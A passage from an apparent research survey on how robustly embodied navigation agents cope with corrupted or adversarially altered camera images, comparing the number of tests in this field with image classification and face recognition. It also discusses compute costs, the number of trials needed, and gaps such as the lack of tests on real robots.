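Other papers mainly present a new agent but include a robustness test. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* does this with colour and depth corruptions. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) describes a VLN agent that chooses a point in its image and uses the depth there to set its next waypoint. Random errors averaging 16% in that depth value lowered its success rate by only 2.8 percentage points, from 66.2%. This test was much milder than corrupting the whole depth image, as Jiang and colleagues did, because it changed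 only one depth value per decision and a correction step moved any waypoint that landed in an obstacle to the nearest free spot.

A broader definition would give a higher count. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), which studies robots pushed off their intended path, describes two robustness benchmarks for robot arms. One, RobustVLA, applies 17 perturbations to three control models. These studies are also closed-loop, but their robots do not carry a camera through a building.

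### Comparison with classifiers and face recognition

Paper counts are hard to compare between fields, so the number of systems researchers have tested in one place is a more useful measure. By Bunzel's count, *RobustBench* had 186 adversarially trained classifiers in July 2026, though they did not all use the same set of images. For face recognition, Kang and colleagues tested 19 models and three commercial services under the same corruptions.

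The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 report compared the error rates of 189 algorithms from 99 developers across demographic groups rather than under perturbations. These counts therefore indicate the size of the testing programme, not the amount of research on robustness.

The largest navigation study in the table tested seven agents, three in VLN and four in ObjectNav, which puts navigation far behind by this measure. Navigation results are also harder to compare across studies. A developer can add a new classifier to the leaderboard and compare it directly with all the earlier ones, but only two later navigation studies in the table, by Peng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, reused the 2021 benchmark in a way that allows a direct comparison with its original agents.

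New navigation benchmarks do not necessarily test robustness to corrupted images. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniNavBench, which has 1,779 routes in 170 simulated scenes. Its instructions combine several tasks, such as following a person into a bedroom and then finding a microwave. The main experiments vary the wording of the instructions, the type of scene and the robot's body, but do not compare clean images with corrupted ones. The paper also compares OmniNavBench with 12 earlier benchmarks by task, robot type and source of routes, but not by whether they include perturbations.

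OmniNavBench varies the camera's viewpoint because its wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots have different heights. But the robots also move differently, and the humanoid fell in 60% to 80% of episodes, so the results can't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

We would learn little from adding corruptions at present, because the agents fail in the great majority of episodes even with clean images. With the original instructions, the best success rate was 8.74%, which fits 9 successes in 103 episodes, and most of the others were below 2%. Losing one of those nine successes would lower the rate by a ninth. Rewording the instructions raised the best rate only to 14.47%. A robustness test on this benchmark would need easier routes or a score that gives credit for partial progress.

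### Why there are so few comparable tests

One cause is how long an episode takes to run. Zhang and Chen report that NaVid takes 0.37 seconds per step and about 70 steps per episode. Their two sets of routes contain 5,508 episodes, so testing one condition takes about 40 hours. Testing twelve corruptions and a clean condition would take about three weeks on the single graphics card they used, not counting simulator time.

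This is about 5 million predictions, not many more than the 3.75 million needed to test a classifier on all 75 corrupted versions of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. But each of the classifier's predictions is a test result, while NaVid produces only one result per episode, or about 72,000 in total. A classifier can also process many photographs at once, whereas an agent must act before it receives its next image.

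Searching for a harmful perturbation takes even longer. Li and Jiang's search averaged about 3.6 minutes per instruction, even for the relatively small agent HAMT. They tested MapGPT on far fewer instructions, probably because of the time required, although they don't say so.

Large tests are feasible despite the resources they require. *CanonNav* (2026) tested navigation with 18 combinations of camera height, angle and field of view in two simulated environments, repeating each case ten times for a total of 103,680 runs. The robot only had to cover 6 to 20 metres between subgoals, so researchers could keep similar tests manageable by using short routes, though they would miss some of the errors that build up on longer ones.

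Results are also hard to combine because the simulators and agents change often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used RoboTHOR, Ying and colleagues used Habitat, and Li and Jiang used the Matterport3D simulator. OmniNavBench uses Isaac Sim, which simulates the physics of each movement instead of placing the agent directly at its next position. By contrast, researchers can test image classifiers on the same photographs for years.

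Even when researchers test the same agent, they tend to use different perturbations. Three studies in the table tested HAMT, one with altered objects, one with ordinary corruptions and one with optimised haze. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* likewise criticises researchers for using different datasets and making few direct comparisons.

Missing training code limits research on remedies. Jiang and colleagues measured the robustness of seven agents but tested their remedies for corrupted images only on ETPNav. They explain that several of the other agents involve no training and that public training code for the rest is limited. Their finding that distillation helped with corrupted depth images therefore comes from a single agent. Measuring robustness requires only a working agent, so missing training code does not explain why researchers do it so rarely.

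Tests on real robots are rare for more practical reasons. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list speed, safety, low cost and reproducibility as advantages of simulation. But *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* tested VLN systems on a robot in ten real scenes and found a substantial gap between simulated and real performance. Performance losses measured in simulation may therefore differ from those on a real robot.

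Existing robot tests are too small to measure how much corrupted images lower success rates. Zhang and Chen ran 20 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in 4 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 8% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 30%, a researcher would need about 90 trials with clean images and 90 with corrupted ones. Testing eight corruptions would take about 810 trials, including the 90 clean ones.

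### Missing comparisons

The next table counts the studies of the three main tasks by type of perturbation. Some studies appear more than once, and the table excludes the 2020 study of question answering.

| Perturbation | PointNav | ObjectNav | VLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image corruption | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Pattern optimised to cause failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered objects or lighting | 0 | 1 | 2 |
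| Changed camera position | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary corruption is no longer neglected in any of the three tasks, but there is little evidence on attacks. Tests of an optimised pattern are missing in ObjectNav, which is an especially important gap because ObjectNav agents rely heavily on their images. The 17 studies also include no confirmed test of a deliberate attack on a real robot.

Even for ordinary corruption, no study in the table is known to have repeated the same real routes with both clean and corrupted images often enough to measure the drop in performance reliably. Jiang and colleagues report only one result per condition, and Zhang and Chen report no results on clean images for comparison.

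Researchers have also not fully tested the same vision model on the same corrupted images in static and closed-loop use. Three studies come close:

- Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same pretrained network in a classifier and in their agents, but the classifier saw web photographs and the agents saw simulated rooms.
- Chen and colleagues tested a detector on 100 separate views of a television and then as part of a navigation agent. This matches the vision model and the object, but covers only one object in one scene.
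- Makowski and colleagues tested VLN models both along a fixed route and while the models controlled their own movements, but they blurred only the remembered images.

The last of these designs would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could blur the current image as well, and show the model both blurred and unblurred images recorded on the route it took by itself.
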